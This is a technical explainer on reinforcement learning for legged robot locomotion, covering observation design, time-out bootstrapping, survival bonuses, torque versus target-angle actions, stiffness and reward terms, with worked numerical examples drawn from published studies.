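PyBullet's default observation contains the change in the robot's height, its direction relative to a distant target, its velocity, the angle and velocity of every joint, and a yes-or-no flag for whether each foot is touching the ground. Reda and colleagues added to this list, then removed something from it, and finally replaced it.

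**A phase variable.** Walking repeats itself, so a clock that tracks the position within each stride might help. If one cycle takes a time $T$, the phase at time $t$ is

$$\phi = \frac{2\pi}{T}\,t, \qquad 0 \le t < T.$$

The policy receives $\sin\phi$ and $\cos\phi$, which stay smooth when $\phi$ jumps from $2\pi$ back to 0 at the end of a stride. Earlier animation research had found that networks often ignore a phase given as an ordinary input, so Reda and colleagues fed it into every layer. Hopper learned faster with the phase and ended with a similar return, while HalfCheetah didn't improve. They argue that the joint angles and velocities already determine the point in the stride, so the phase only restates known information in a more convenient form. They also got $T$ from a controller they had already trained. A designer with a new robot and no working gait would have to guess $T$, so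 even Hopper's faster learning depended partly on having that controller.

**Joint positions in space.** Animation researchers usually give the policy the position of each joint relative to the body as well as its angle, and reinforcement learning researchers usually don't. The positions add no information, because the angles and the lengths of the limbs determine them. But the network has to do the conversion. For a flat two-part leg with a thigh of length $l_1$ and a shin of length $l_2$, the foot is

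$$l_1\cos\theta_1 + l_2\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)$$

below the hip, where $\theta_1$ is the hip angle and $\theta_2$ the knee angle. In three dimensions and with more joints the formula gets much longer, and the height of a foot above the floor is something a walking policy badly needs to know. With the positions added, Humanoid learned faster and reached the same final return. The benefit for Walker2D was negligible, as one would expect from a short flat leg.

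**Contact flags.** Removing the flags made Ant's final return worse and left Hopper, Walker2D and HalfCheetah unaffected. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the number of contact points, which they give as six for Ant, one for Hopper, two for Walker2D and four for HalfCheetah. The paper's appendix swaps two of these numbers, giving four for Ant and six for HalfCheetah. The appendix seems more likely to be right, because Ant has four legs. If it is, the explanation fails, because HalfCheetah has the most contact flags and was unaffected by their removal. The cause of Ant's worse return is therefore uncertain. Reda and colleagues add that other forms of contact information, such as the force on each foot, might behave differently.

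MuJoCo's versions of these robots don't include contact flags in the observation. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists 17 observed values for Walker2D, all heights, angles and velocities. The distance the robot has travelled is deliberately left out. According to the documentation, this can serve as an inductive bias towards a gait that doesn't depend on the robot's position.

**Layers from a trained network.** In image recognition, the early layers of a trained network often make a good starting point for a new one. To try the equivalent in simulated walking, Reda and colleagues trained a policy, removed its output layer, and used the remaining layers to turn each observation into 256 numbers. A new agent then received these numbers as its observation. On Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, the new agent learned as quickly as the original at first but stopped improving earlier.

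Those 256 numbers must contain enough information to walk as well as before, because putting the old output layer back on top of them would reproduce the old policy exactly. The difficulty must therefore be in learning from them. Reda and colleagues suggest that the trained layers have specialised in the situations a competent walker gets into and represent other situations poorly, and a new agent spends its early training in those other situations. TD3 also has to estimate how good each action is, and features that are good enough for choosing an action may not be good enough for that.

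In these tests, redundant inputs never raised the final return, but some made learning faster, mostly on the robot with the hardest geometry. With 10 seeds and a handful of simple robots, this is only a pattern. Robots whose sensors miss part of the state are different, because an extra input can give the policy information it has no other way to get.

### Action repeat and torque limits

At 60 simulation steps a second, Reda and colleagues found a different best action repeat for almost every robot:

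| Robot | Best action repeat | Decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker2D | 1 | 60 |
| Ant | 2 | 30 |
| Humanoid | 3 or 4 | 20 or 15 |
| HalfCheetah | Little difference | |

For Hopper and Walker2D the best value was the lowest possible, so an even higher rate might have been better. Reda and colleagues conclude that rates that are too high or too low usually hurt performance.

Changing the action repeat affects more than the decision rate, however. TD3 updates its networks once per decision, so at a repeat of 4 it makes a quarter as many updates for the same amount of simulated walking. If the discount stays at 0.99, the agent also looks four times as far ahead in simulated time. Either change could help or hurt performance on a particular robot. Humanoid may do better with slow decisions partly because the agent looks further ahead.

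The Farama Foundation recommends 0.01 to 0.1 seconds per decision for people who load their own robots into the MuJoCo environments, because shorter intervals allow more precise movement but need more actions to reach a goal. Its own Walker2D uses 0.008 seconds, just below that range. Few researchers would notice, since the interval is the product of two other numbers, a frame skip of 4 and a simulation step of 2 milliseconds.

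The torque limit sets how strong the robot is. Reda and colleagues report results from *Learning locomotion* (2019), in which Abdolhosseini multiplied the default limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained policies with PPO. Higher limits led to higher returns. With lower limits, the agent was more likely to get stuck in a poor strategy, and below a threshold it failed to walk at all.

Part of this had to happen, since a higher limit rules out fewer gaits and can never lower the best possible return. But the failure to walk could mean either that the robot is too weak for any gait or that a gait exists and training can't find it. Abdolhosseini's thesis supports the second explanation, at least for some limits. Training under realistic limits from the start hindered learning, whereas a curriculum that imposed them gradually gave more realistic movement without a loss in performance. Reda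 and colleagues reason that a strong robot finds a workable gait more easily, and that tightening the limits later makes that gait more natural. Leaving the limits high tends to produce unnatural movement, which the return doesn't measure.

### Why a time-out isn't an ending

A simulated robot that can walk could keep walking forever, so designers end each episode after about 1,000 steps and restart the robot from somewhere else to collect more varied experience. Many training programs have handled this cut-off wrongly.

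The trouble comes from the way the algorithm learns values. After each step, TD3 compares its current estimate with a target,

$$y = r + \gamma\, I\, \hat Q(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received and $\hat Q(s')$ is the estimated value of what follows. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. The switch $I$ is normally 1. When the robot falls, $I$ is 0, because there will be no more rewards and the last one is all that is left.

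With a discount of 0.99, a robot that earns 1 per step and never falls has a true value of 100, and an ordinary target gives the same value: 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. At step 1,000 the episode reaches its time limit. If the program treats this as a fall, $I$ becomes 0 and the target drops from 100 to 1. But the robot was walking just as well at step 1,000 as at step 999, and its observation doesn't include the time, so the network receives contradictory targets for what looks like the same situation and learns a compromise between them.

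If the gait looks the same throughout the episode, one bad target in a thousand lowers the estimate $V$ from 100 to about 91, the solution of $V = 1 + 0.99 \times 0.999 \times V$. With episodes of 300 steps, it settles at about 75. An equal error in every state would do little harm, since the policy only needs to know which actions are better. But this error lowers the value of states that a good gait reaches, while a robot that falls at step 50 never reaches the time limit.

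Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two cases. If the time limit is part of the task, the policy should know how much time remains, so the remaining time belongs in the observation. If the limit exists only for training, the program should keep $I = 1$ at a time-out and bootstrap as usual. In a small grid example, the agent can reach a goal worth 50 or one worth 20, each move costs 1, and an episode lasts three steps. An agent that knows the time heads for the nearest goal if it can get there and otherwise stays where it is. An agent that bootstraps at time-outs heads for the more rewarding goal, which is correct if the three-step limit exists only for training. The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't arrive in time, so its behaviour is wrong in both cases.

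In tests with PPO on the standard robot tasks, Pardo and colleagues included the remaining time in some agents' input. Agents without this input often kept pace at first and then levelled off, because an agent reaches the time limit more often as it improves and so receives more of the contradictory targets. On Hopper with 300-step episodes, the agent with the time input learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which is right for a 300-step task but useless for a robot that has to keep going.

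For the second case, they trained Hopper and Walker2D agents in 300-step episodes, with ten seeds, and then ran them for up to a million steps. Agents that bootstrapped at time-outs did far better than ordinary PPO, even when it was trained on the full 1,000 steps. A Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

Reda and colleagues repeated the comparison with TD3, under the name "infinite bootstrap". Performance improved significantly, most of all for Ant and HalfCheetah, the robots that most readily reach the time limit. HalfCheetah episodes can end only at the limit. Time-outs should also cause trouble for algorithms like TD3 that learn from stored experience, because how often episodes time out depends on how good the policy is, and old records reflect earlier policies. Pardo and colleagues tested this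 on a grid task where earlier researchers had found that a larger store of experience made learning much worse. Once the agent bootstrapped at time-outs, the size of the store made almost no difference.

The size of the gain varies. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same correction raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% on flat and rough ground, and the robot could learn to walk without it. That gain is smaller than the difference between a policy that hops for two hours and one that doesn't.

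OpenAI Gym, for years the standard interface between algorithms and environments, made the mistake easy because it didn't clearly separate the two kinds of ending. Its successor, *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), has one signal for termination, which depends on the state reached, and another for truncation, which depends on the clock. In the paper's example, a car has to finish a race of a set number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the best policy may cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later. If it is a truncation, the best policy drives as though the race will continue, and loses a little time.

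Bootstrapping at time-outs but not at true endings is now standard practice for algorithms that reuse stored experience, according to *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Another remedy is to let the episode run on past the limit and count the extra rewards. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this and derives how far to go. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, then stopping $k$ steps after the limit leaves out at most

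$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99, getting this below 1 takes 459 extra steps. That lengthens the simulation of a 1,000-step episode by nearly half, but avoids relying on an estimate that may be poor early in training. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this weakness, and suggest varying the starting states enough for the agent to learn reliable values.

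Designers can also switch off episode termination. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) did this for one group of agents on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, and also doubled the action repeat. It compares results with both changes and with neither, so how much each contributed is unclear.

### The survival bonus

Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D policies with survival bonuses of 0, 1 (the default) and 5, then scored them all without the bonus so the results were on the same scale.

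The default bonus did significantly better than the other two settings. With no bonus, the robot didn't discover a basic gait and ended up falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced and never took a step.

A made-up example shows how both failures can come about. Suppose that walking earns 2 per step for speed, that standing still earns nothing for speed, and that the discount is 0.99. A half-trained walker goes for 100 steps and falls. Over 100 steps, a constant reward of 1 adds up to (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/0.01, or about 63.4, against 100 if it continues forever. The discounted returns are:

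| Survival bonus | Stand still forever | Walk, then fall after 100 steps | Walk forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 127 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 190 | 300 |
| 5 | 500 | 444 | 700 |

At a bonus of 1, the clumsy walker scores 190 and the robot that stands still scores 100. At a bonus of 5, the robot that stands still scores higher, 500 to 444. Their scores are equal at a bonus of about 3.5.

Walking forever is the best of the three policies in every row. Raising the bonus doesn't change this, because a steady walker collects it too, but it does make walking harder to learn. An agent has to walk badly before it can walk forever, and with a large bonus, walking badly earns less than standing. In this example, a walker has to stay up for 41 steps before it earns more than standing at a bonus of 1, and for 125 steps at a bonus of 5. An agent that has learned to stand therefore gets less reward when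 it occasionally tries a few steps.

The zero row obscures the opposite problem, which is that without a bonus for staying upright, a robot can earn more by falling than by moving safely. For example, one robot might lunge forward for a reward of 3 per step and crash after 30 steps, while another shuffles safely for 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lunge is worth 78 and the shuffle 50. Adding a bonus of 1 per step raises the lunge to 104 and the shuffle to 150. A small bonus therefore makes staying upright worth learning, and the robot can then learn to shuffle faster.

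Raising the bonus from 1 to 5 also makes all returns several times larger, and TD3's learning rate and reward scaling were not adjusted to compensate. Some of the poor result at 5 may therefore come from the reward-scale problem familiar from Atari games rather than from the incentive to stand still.

Removing the bonus helped with a different algorithm. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained policies without estimating values. Their method nudges the policy's weights in random directions, runs an episode with each version, and moves the weights towards the versions that scored higher. On the MuJoCo robots, it kept finding policies that stood still for a thousand steps. When Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only for scoring, the robots learned to walk.

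They suspect that designers added the bonus for policies that choose their actions partly at random. Random actions keep a robot from settling into a motionless stance, but they also make it fall, which the bonus discourages. Their own policies were deterministic. TD3's policy is also deterministic, but the algorithm adds random noise to its actions during training, which may be why it needed the bonus. A bonus of 0 worked for one algorithm and failed for the other, so the right survival bonus depends on the algorithm as well as the robot.

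The bonus also distorts scores. MuJoCo's Humanoid receives 5 points per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000, minus a small penalty for effort. If it topples forward at the very end, it scores more than 5,000. Earlier papers had counted the task as learned at 2,500 or 5,280 points, and a robot that never moves could reach the first threshold. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000.

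Discounting limits the influence of the survival bonus, and removing discounting can make the robot stand still again. When Pardo and colleagues trained standard PPO on Hopper with a discount of 1 and no information about the time, the robot learned to stay actively in place and collect at least the bonus. Without discounting, a bonus a hundred steps away counts as much as one now, and a fall forfeits all future bonuses.

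The defaults have changed little since. For the current MuJoCo Walker2D, the Farama Foundation lists a bonus of 1 per step and a speed reward of 1 for each metre per second, so standing still earns as much per step as the speed reward for walking at 1 metre per second. Until the latest version, the robot received the bonus even on the step when it fell. This added only one point per fall, because the episode ended there, but the Farama Foundation reports that fixing the error made learning faster.

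*HuMBLE* (2026), which trains a full-size humanoid on recordings of human movement, also gives a constant survival bonus at each step. The bonus discourages ending episodes early and keeps the total reward positive. Keeping it positive matters when an environment has many penalties. Suppose a clumsy humanoid's penalties exceed its other rewards by 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is −50 if it stays up forever and about −0.5 if it falls at once, so falling is the better policy. Adding a bonus of 1 per step changes these returns to 50 and about 0.5, which makes staying up the better policy.

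## Joint torques or joint targets: what the policy is allowed to command

The walking robots in PyBullet take motor torques as commands, while most real walking robots take target joint angles, which a PD controller turns into torques. Two papers from the University of British Columbia, co-written by Michiel van de Panne, reached different conclusions about which type of command is better for learning.

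### Four kinds of command for the same bodies

Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, simulated three figures that move in a vertical plane: a two-legged walker with 7 links, a raptor with 19 and a dog with 21. Each policy learned to copy a reference motion, such as a walk or a bound, and chose an action 60 times a second. The actions took one of four forms:

- Torques. The policy sets the torque at each joint, which stays constant until the next decision.
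- Target angles. A PD controller pulls each joint towards the angle the policy chose.
- Target velocities. A controller applies a torque proportional to the gap between the target velocity and the actual one.
- Muscle activations. The policy sets how hard each simulated muscle contracts. Muscles only pull, so they come in opposing pairs, and the dog needs 44 actions instead of 20.

Commanding torques requires no extra parameters. Peng and van de Panne chose the controller gains by hand, but the dog's muscles have 282 parameters, so they tuned these with an automatic search that took about 50 hours for each character and motion.

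Each policy trained on 32 million steps, about six days of simulated time. In the table, the first number is the final score, where 1 is the highest possible reward. The second is the area under the learning curve, which measures learning speed and also runs from 0 to 1.

| Motion | Torques | Target velocities | Target angles | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walk | 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.63 | 0.95 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.72 |
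| Biped, march | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.95 / 0.56 |
| Biped, run | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.54 |
| Raptor, run copied from a simulated controller | 0.73 / 0.51 | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.63 |
| Raptor, run drawn by hand | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.87 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.73 |
| Dog, bound | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.68 |
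| Dog, rear-up | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.79 |

Policies that output target angles came within 0.01 of the best final score on every motion and learned fastest on six of the seven (Peng and van de Panne write five, but it is six by their scores). The gap between torques and target angles was small for two of the three biped motions and large for the raptor and the dog, so the choice seems to matter more for more complex bodies.

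Peng and van de Panne also pushed the figures' trunks with random forces. Target angles were among the most robust actions for every motion. Torques did much worse than the others on the biped's walk, and muscles did worst on the raptor's run. The results on uneven ground showed few clear patterns, although the dog's torque policy did surprisingly well on bumps with a jittery, unnatural gait. Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter prevented the trunk from staying on the ground long enough to count as a fall.

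The muscle policies' movements were judged the most natural and responsive. The scores don't reflect this because the reward measures similarity to the reference motion, which doesn't specify how an animal would respond to a push.

### What the feedback loop does

A PD controller keeps recomputing the torque between the policy's decisions, while a torque commanded directly by the policy stays constant until the next decision. If a foot catches on something and the knee bends further than intended, the controller pushes back before the policy receives a new observation. This should matter more when decisions are further apart. Peng and van de Panne trained separate policies at 15, 30, 60 and 120 decisions a second, and found that performance fell faster with torques than with target angles or velocities as the rate decreased. Ha and colleagues report that on real robots, a policy that commands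 torques may have to run 1,000 times a second, while one that commands target angles can run 50 times a second with the PD controller running at 1,000.

The loop also changes the effect of the noise that an untrained policy adds to its actions to explore. Random torques average to zero, so nothing holds the body up, and it twitches and collapses. Random target angles around a standing pose produce a slightly different posture each time, and the controller supplies the torque needed to hold it, up to the limits of its stiffness. Early experience therefore contains more standing and stepping and less lying on the floor.

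In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) removed the first of these advantages by running the controller at the same rate as the policy, so it made no corrections between decisions. They trained PPO with ten seeds on standard benchmark tasks, and no action type was best on every task. Target angles and velocities beat torques on Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, but torques did significantly better on Walker-walk, a walking task.

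To find out why, Schneider and colleagues plotted how PPO's training objective changed as they moved the network's weights in two random directions. On Reacher, the surface was rugged for torques and smoother for the other action types, which fits the scores. On Walker-walk, the surfaces looked alike although the scores differed. The team also measured how accurately PPO estimated the direction in which to update the policy. On Reacher, the better-performing agents had less accurate estimates. They conclude that these analyses can't yet explain all the differences.

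### Learning to walk with no motion to copy

Reda and colleagues gave the PyBullet robots target angles instead of torques and kept the benchmark's reward for moving forward. The policy still made 60 decisions a second, and a PD controller recomputed the torque five times per decision. Policies that commanded target angles often learned faster early on, but could settle on a lower return than those that commanded torques. Target angles may also make it harder for the policy to react quickly as the robot speeds up.

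The lower returns come partly from the same stability that helps at the start. With target angles, a policy can stand still by outputting one constant set of numbers and collect the survival bonus, so training can get stuck there. This is less likely with torques, because the policy has to keep adjusting to stay upright. The problem was worst on Walker2D, where Reda and colleagues trained the target-angle agent for 180,000 steps from more varied starting poses before returning it to the usual ones. On the other robots, they doubled the exploration noise for target angles. Target angles still reached lower returns on some robots, even with help that the torque agents didn't get.

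Reda and colleagues give two reasons why their result differs from Peng and van de Panne's. First, a reference motion already supplies good target angles, which the policy only has to adjust. Second, designers built the benchmarks, including the starting states and the reward, around torques.

The first reason needs some qualification, because Peng and van de Panne describe policies that output the whole target angle, whereas in many later imitation systems the policy outputs a correction to the reference angles. The reference helped in other ways. Each policy observed the reference pose, and episodes started at random points along the reference motion, so the figure often began in mid-stride. Standing still also scores badly when the reward compares the body with a moving reference.

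The discount factors also differed. Peng and van de Panne used 0.9, which gives a horizon of about a sixth of a second at 60 decisions a second. That is long enough to match the next few poses of a reference, but a robot with no reference has to discover that a step now leads to reward later. Reda and colleagues used 0.99 and a different algorithm. Neither paper varied these factors separately, so their disagreement shows that the best action space depends on the rest of the environment, but not which part matters most.

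Target angles nonetheless became the default for real robots, which Ha and colleagues attribute partly to Peng and van de Panne's result. Most of this work uses a standing pose instead of a reference motion, and the policy outputs offsets from that pose.

### How stiffness and scale set the first attempts

With target angles, the designer also has to choose the gains and the scale that turns the network's output into an angle. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) uses a common setup for the Unitree Go2, a 15-kilogram four-legged robot, as one of its baselines. This setup multiplies each output by 0.25 radians, adds the result to the standing pose, and sets the stiffness $k_p$ to 20. The hip motor can produce at most 23.7 newton-metres.

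Suppose an untrained policy outputs random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hip is at rest in the standing pose. An output of 1 then has these effects under three settings:

| Stiffness $k_p$ | Scale (radians) | Target's distance from the standing pose | Initial torque demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 14° | 5 N·m |
| 100 | 0.25 | 14° | 25 N·m |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3° | 5 N·m |

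In the first row, the robot tries a range of postures with gentle torques. In the second, about a third of outputs command more torque than the motor can produce, so the robot starts by jerking its legs at full strength. In the third, the torques are gentle again, but the legs barely leave the standing pose, and the policy may take a long time to discover a step. The settings mostly determine where the search begins, since a trained policy can still output larger numbers. In the first row, an output of 4.7 would reach the motor's limit, but random noise almost never produces one that large.

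The Go2's knee motor is stronger, with a limit of 45.4 newton-metres, so the same output of 1 uses 21% of the hip's strength and 11% of the knee's. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (2026) describes a rule that removes this difference by giving each joint its own scale:

$$\text{scale} = 0.25 \times \frac{\text{torque limit}}{k_p}$$

An output of 1 then corresponds to a quarter of the torque limit at every joint. For the Go2 with a stiffness of 20, the action scale would be 0.30 radians at the hip and 0.57 at the knee.

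Designers still disagree about stiffness. *STRIDE* (2026), a method for training humanoids quickly, uses a high stiffness of 60 on the grounds that stiff, well-damped joints make the effect of each action more predictable, so the robot is easier to stabilise early in training. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (2026) uses a low stiffness for the joints that drive the robot forward, about 10 at the hip and 15 at the knee, compared with 100 for the hip's sideways and twisting movements. Its policy commands both a torque and a target angle for the driving joints, because with target angles alone the spring would have to both track the target and produce the push. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper cites no earlier test of this combination.

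### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025), in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, made stiffness part of the action. Their policy for a four-legged robot outputs 12 target angles plus one or more stiffness values between 20 and 60, and the stiffness determines the damping. They tested four ways of sharing the stiffness values among the joints and compared them with two policies whose stiffness was fixed, one at 20 and the other at 50.

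The table gives the share of simulated pushes that the robot survived. Training included pushes of up to 150 newtons.

| What the policy chooses | Number of actions | Pushes up to 150 N | Pushes up to 300 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffness for every joint | 24 | 98.7% | 90.4% |
| Stiffness for hips, thighs and knees | 15 | 100% | 81.6% |
| Stiffness for each leg | 16 | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| Leg and joint-type values, multiplied | 19 | 99.3% | 83.9% |
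| Nothing (fixed at 20) | 12 | 99.1% | 83.1% |
| Nothing (fixed at 50) | 12 | 99.8% | 81.8% |

Choosing one stiffness per leg gave the smallest error in following a commanded speed, at all three speeds tested. Choosing a separate stiffness for each joint gave the largest error, although that policy handled hard pushes best. The per-joint action space can express everything the per-leg one can, so grouping the joints by leg is an inductive bias, and it seems to have helped in ordinary walking.

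Gains over a fixed stiffness were modest. The policy with per-leg stiffness survived 2.6 percentage points more of the pushes than the policy with stiffness fixed at 20, which used the least energy of all. The method's main benefit is that it removes the need to tune stiffness. A fixed stiffness of 20 tracked speed poorly and 50 used more energy, so a designer who fixes the value has to trade speed tracking against energy use.

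### Torque policies that start weak

Researchers have kept working on torque policies because a robot that commands torques directly can yield when something pushes it. A stiff PD controller keeps forcing a stuck leg towards its target. In *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026) trained a torque policy in simulation for the Unitree B1, a heavy four-legged robot. The simulated robot reached 3.5 metres per second and climbed stairs without cameras. The policy also did not use the trunk's linear velocity, which is hard to measure on a real robot.

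Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, trained a torque policy for the Go2 and restricted it at first. The torque limit and the decision rate both grow during training according to

$$G(t) = e^{-e^{-k(t-t_0)}},$$

an S-shaped curve that biologists use for growth. The torque limit rises from 7.05 towards 23.5 newton-metres and the rate from 100 towards 200 decisions a second. With the published settings, the limit is already about 9 newton-metres when training starts and has reached about 20 when it ends. The real robot gets the full 23.5. The reward changes on the same schedule, from moving forward at all to following precise commands.

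The policy's output also passes through a simplified muscle model, which smooths it over time and then computes the torque as

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{limit}}\,\alpha\left(1 - \text{sign}(\alpha)\,\frac{\dot q}{\dot q_{\text{limit}}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the smoothed signal, between −1 and 1, and $\dot q$ is the joint's velocity. Multiplying out the bracket gives a torque proportional to $\alpha$ minus a term proportional to the velocity. The second term is a damper, like the one in the PD rule. SATA's designers removed the spring and kept a form of local feedback.

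The feedback appears to be essential. Without the muscle model, the robot never learned a coherent gait and shuffled its feet or walked on three legs. But the model also includes the smoothing and a fatigue signal that the policy receives as an input, so the experiment doesn't show which part the robot needed. Without the growth schedule, the robot walked well at 0.7 metres per second but not at 1.5, the fastest speed in training. With both the muscle model and the schedule, it reached 2 metres per second.

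On the real Go2, Li and colleagues ran five trials each of sideways pushes, soft ground, a low tunnel and downward stomps. SATA succeeded every time. A standard target-angle policy succeeded in 80% of trials with pushes, 40% on soft ground, 0% in the tunnel and 20% with stomps. The manufacturer's controller, which doesn't use learning, succeeded in 80%, 100%, 0% and 80%, in the same order. The tunnel was about 30 centimetres high and pressed the robot down to half its normal height, which suits a controller that yields. The policies also differed in their rewards, inputs and decision rates, so these results don't isolate the effect of commanding torques.

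This schedule loosens the torque limits during training, whereas Abdolhosseini's tightened them. Both can make sense. Abdolhosseini's walkers had to end up weak. The Go2 ends up with plenty of torque, but random torques across the whole range throw it about. A good starting range has to be wide enough to contain a workable gait and narrow enough for random actions to come near it.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPO*, tested the growth schedule separately from the rest of SATA. If the policy's raw output is $a$, the robot receives

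$$\tilde a = \beta_t \tanh(a/\beta_t),$$

where $\beta_t$ grows towards the torque limit. Small outputs pass through almost unchanged, and large ones flatten out at $\beta_t$. Liao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the noise in PPO's updates that is proportional to $\beta_t^2$, so halving the range cuts the bound to a quarter. A lower bound on noise-related error doesn't prove a higher return, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

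SATA's growth curve did better than a fixed range, linear growth and another S-shaped curve on both a four-legged and a six-legged robot. Linear growth did worst overall and was often unstable, so widening the range gradually doesn't help unless the timing is right. If all the printed schedules count time in the same units, the linear one opens the full range when SATA's curve has reached only 15%, so they differ in speed as well as shape. On a real Go2, with ten trials per test, the policy trained with growth survived every sideways push, stretch of difficult ground and stomp. Ordinary PPO with torques survived 0%, 20% and 40% of these trials, respectively.

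### Temporary forces on the body

A robot that makes random joint movements mostly stays where it is. In *WARL*, Yoneda, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026) sent random target angles to 100 copies of an 18-kilogram four-legged robot for ten seconds, and the robots stayed within about 1 metre of where they started. They then added random external forces and torques to the trunk. Forces of up to 100 newtons made little difference, but with forces of up to 500 newtons some robots travelled more than 10 metres.

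This suggested letting the policy use such forces during training and then taking them away. WARL alternates between two phases:

1. One network controls the joints and another controls the force on the trunk, up to 1,000 newtons, more than five times the robot's weight. The program stores the forces from successful episodes.
2. The joint network trains alone while the simulator replays the stored forces at 80% strength.

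The maximum force falls by a fifth after each round until it is below 1% of its original value, which takes 21 rounds. The finished policy commands only joint angles.

Two different robots learned to jump over a half-metre hurdle, climb a ledge, leap a gap, cross a gap with footholds, do a backflip and do a barrel roll. The first four tasks shared one reward, and their terrain did not gradually get harder. On the hurdle, the success rate with the force reached nearly 100% within about 100 training iterations, but learning to do without it took about 2,000. An agent trained on the same reward with only joint commands rarely succeeded. An agent that skipped the second phase succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

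The temporary forces also influenced which solution the robots found. In the task with footholds, the robot learned to jump straight over a 1.4-metre gap instead of using the two small platforms in it. Yoneda and colleagues think that exploration with the forces dominated, so the robot never discovered the platforms. Although the final action space was the same as an ordinary policy's, the robot's behaviour still reflected how it had explored. The evidence comes from simulation, including a check in a second simulator.

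### Removing one group of actions and training again

Banuş and colleagues had their policy issue much higher-level commands than torques or joint angles. A conventional controller already lets the Go2 walk without learning, and the policy adjusts that controller through 25 numbers: changes to the trunk's velocity, the forces that the feet should apply, where the feet land, the trunk's height and the pace of the gait. To find out which groups of numbers mattered, they trained a new policy from scratch with one group fixed at its neutral value. Blocking a group in an already trained policy would instead have measured how much that policy relied on it, since the policy could not have learned to compensate with its other actions.

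They tested each policy in simulation with sudden changes in velocity of 0.5 to 5 metres per second in six directions.

| Group held fixed | Share of disturbances survived |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4% |
| Foot placement | 66.6% |
| Trunk velocity | 75.1% |
| Foot forces | 75.9% |
| Pace of the gait | 76.3% |
| Trunk height | 76.9% |

Fixing foot placement caused the largest loss, far more than the variation between training runs of the full controller, which had a standard deviation of 1.15 percentage points over three runs. The losses from fixing height and pace were 0.6 and 1.1 points, and these could be chance because Banuş and colleagues trained only one policy for each fixed group.

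Averages also hide differences between directions. Without control over foot placement, the robot could withstand only much weaker sideways disturbances but slightly stronger downward ones. With a fixed pace, it used less mechanical power in ordinary walking.

The joint-angle baseline survived 54.0% of the disturbances, and a non-learning controller that plans foot forces by optimisation survived 50.4%. Banuş and colleagues caution against judging joint angles by the baseline's result, because that policy had a different reward, inputs and training disturbances, and could have been trained for this test. Their own ablation is a cleaner comparison because it changes only the commands the policy can issue.

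## Reward terms for walking robots

The reward for a walking robot is usually a weighted sum of a dozen or more terms. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) lists all 14 terms of a reward for the Unitree G1. The robot should match a commanded forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Fifty times a second, the program computes the weighted sum of the terms and multiplies it by 0.02, the length of a step in seconds.

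### One reward table, term by term

The last two columns of the table are for a made-up robot that walks forward at 1 metre per second with small errors. They leave out the final factor of 0.02.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1.0 | 0.1 m/s too slow | 0.96 |
| Turning-rate tracking | exp(−error²/0.25) | 1.0 | 0.1 rad/s off | 0.96 |
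| Survival bonus | 1 until the robot falls | 0.15 | Upright | 0.15 |
| Trunk rocking | Squared roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | 0.5 rad/s | −0.013 |
| Trunk tilt | Squared horizontal part of the gravity direction, as seen from the trunk | −1.0 | 5° lean | −0.008 |
| Joint velocity | Sum of squares | −0.001 | 12 leg joints at 2 rad/s | −0.048 |
| Joint acceleration | Sum of squares | −0.00000025 | 12 leg joints at 50 rad/s² | −0.008 |
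| Action change | Squared difference from the previous action | −0.05 | 12 outputs change by 0.2 | −0.024 |
| Joint limits | Radians beyond the limit | −5.0 | None | 0 |
| Energy | Torque times joint velocity, ignoring sign | −0.00002 | 147 watts | −0.003 |
| Arm posture | Radians away from the default pose | −0.1 | 4 joints off by 0.1 | −0.04 |
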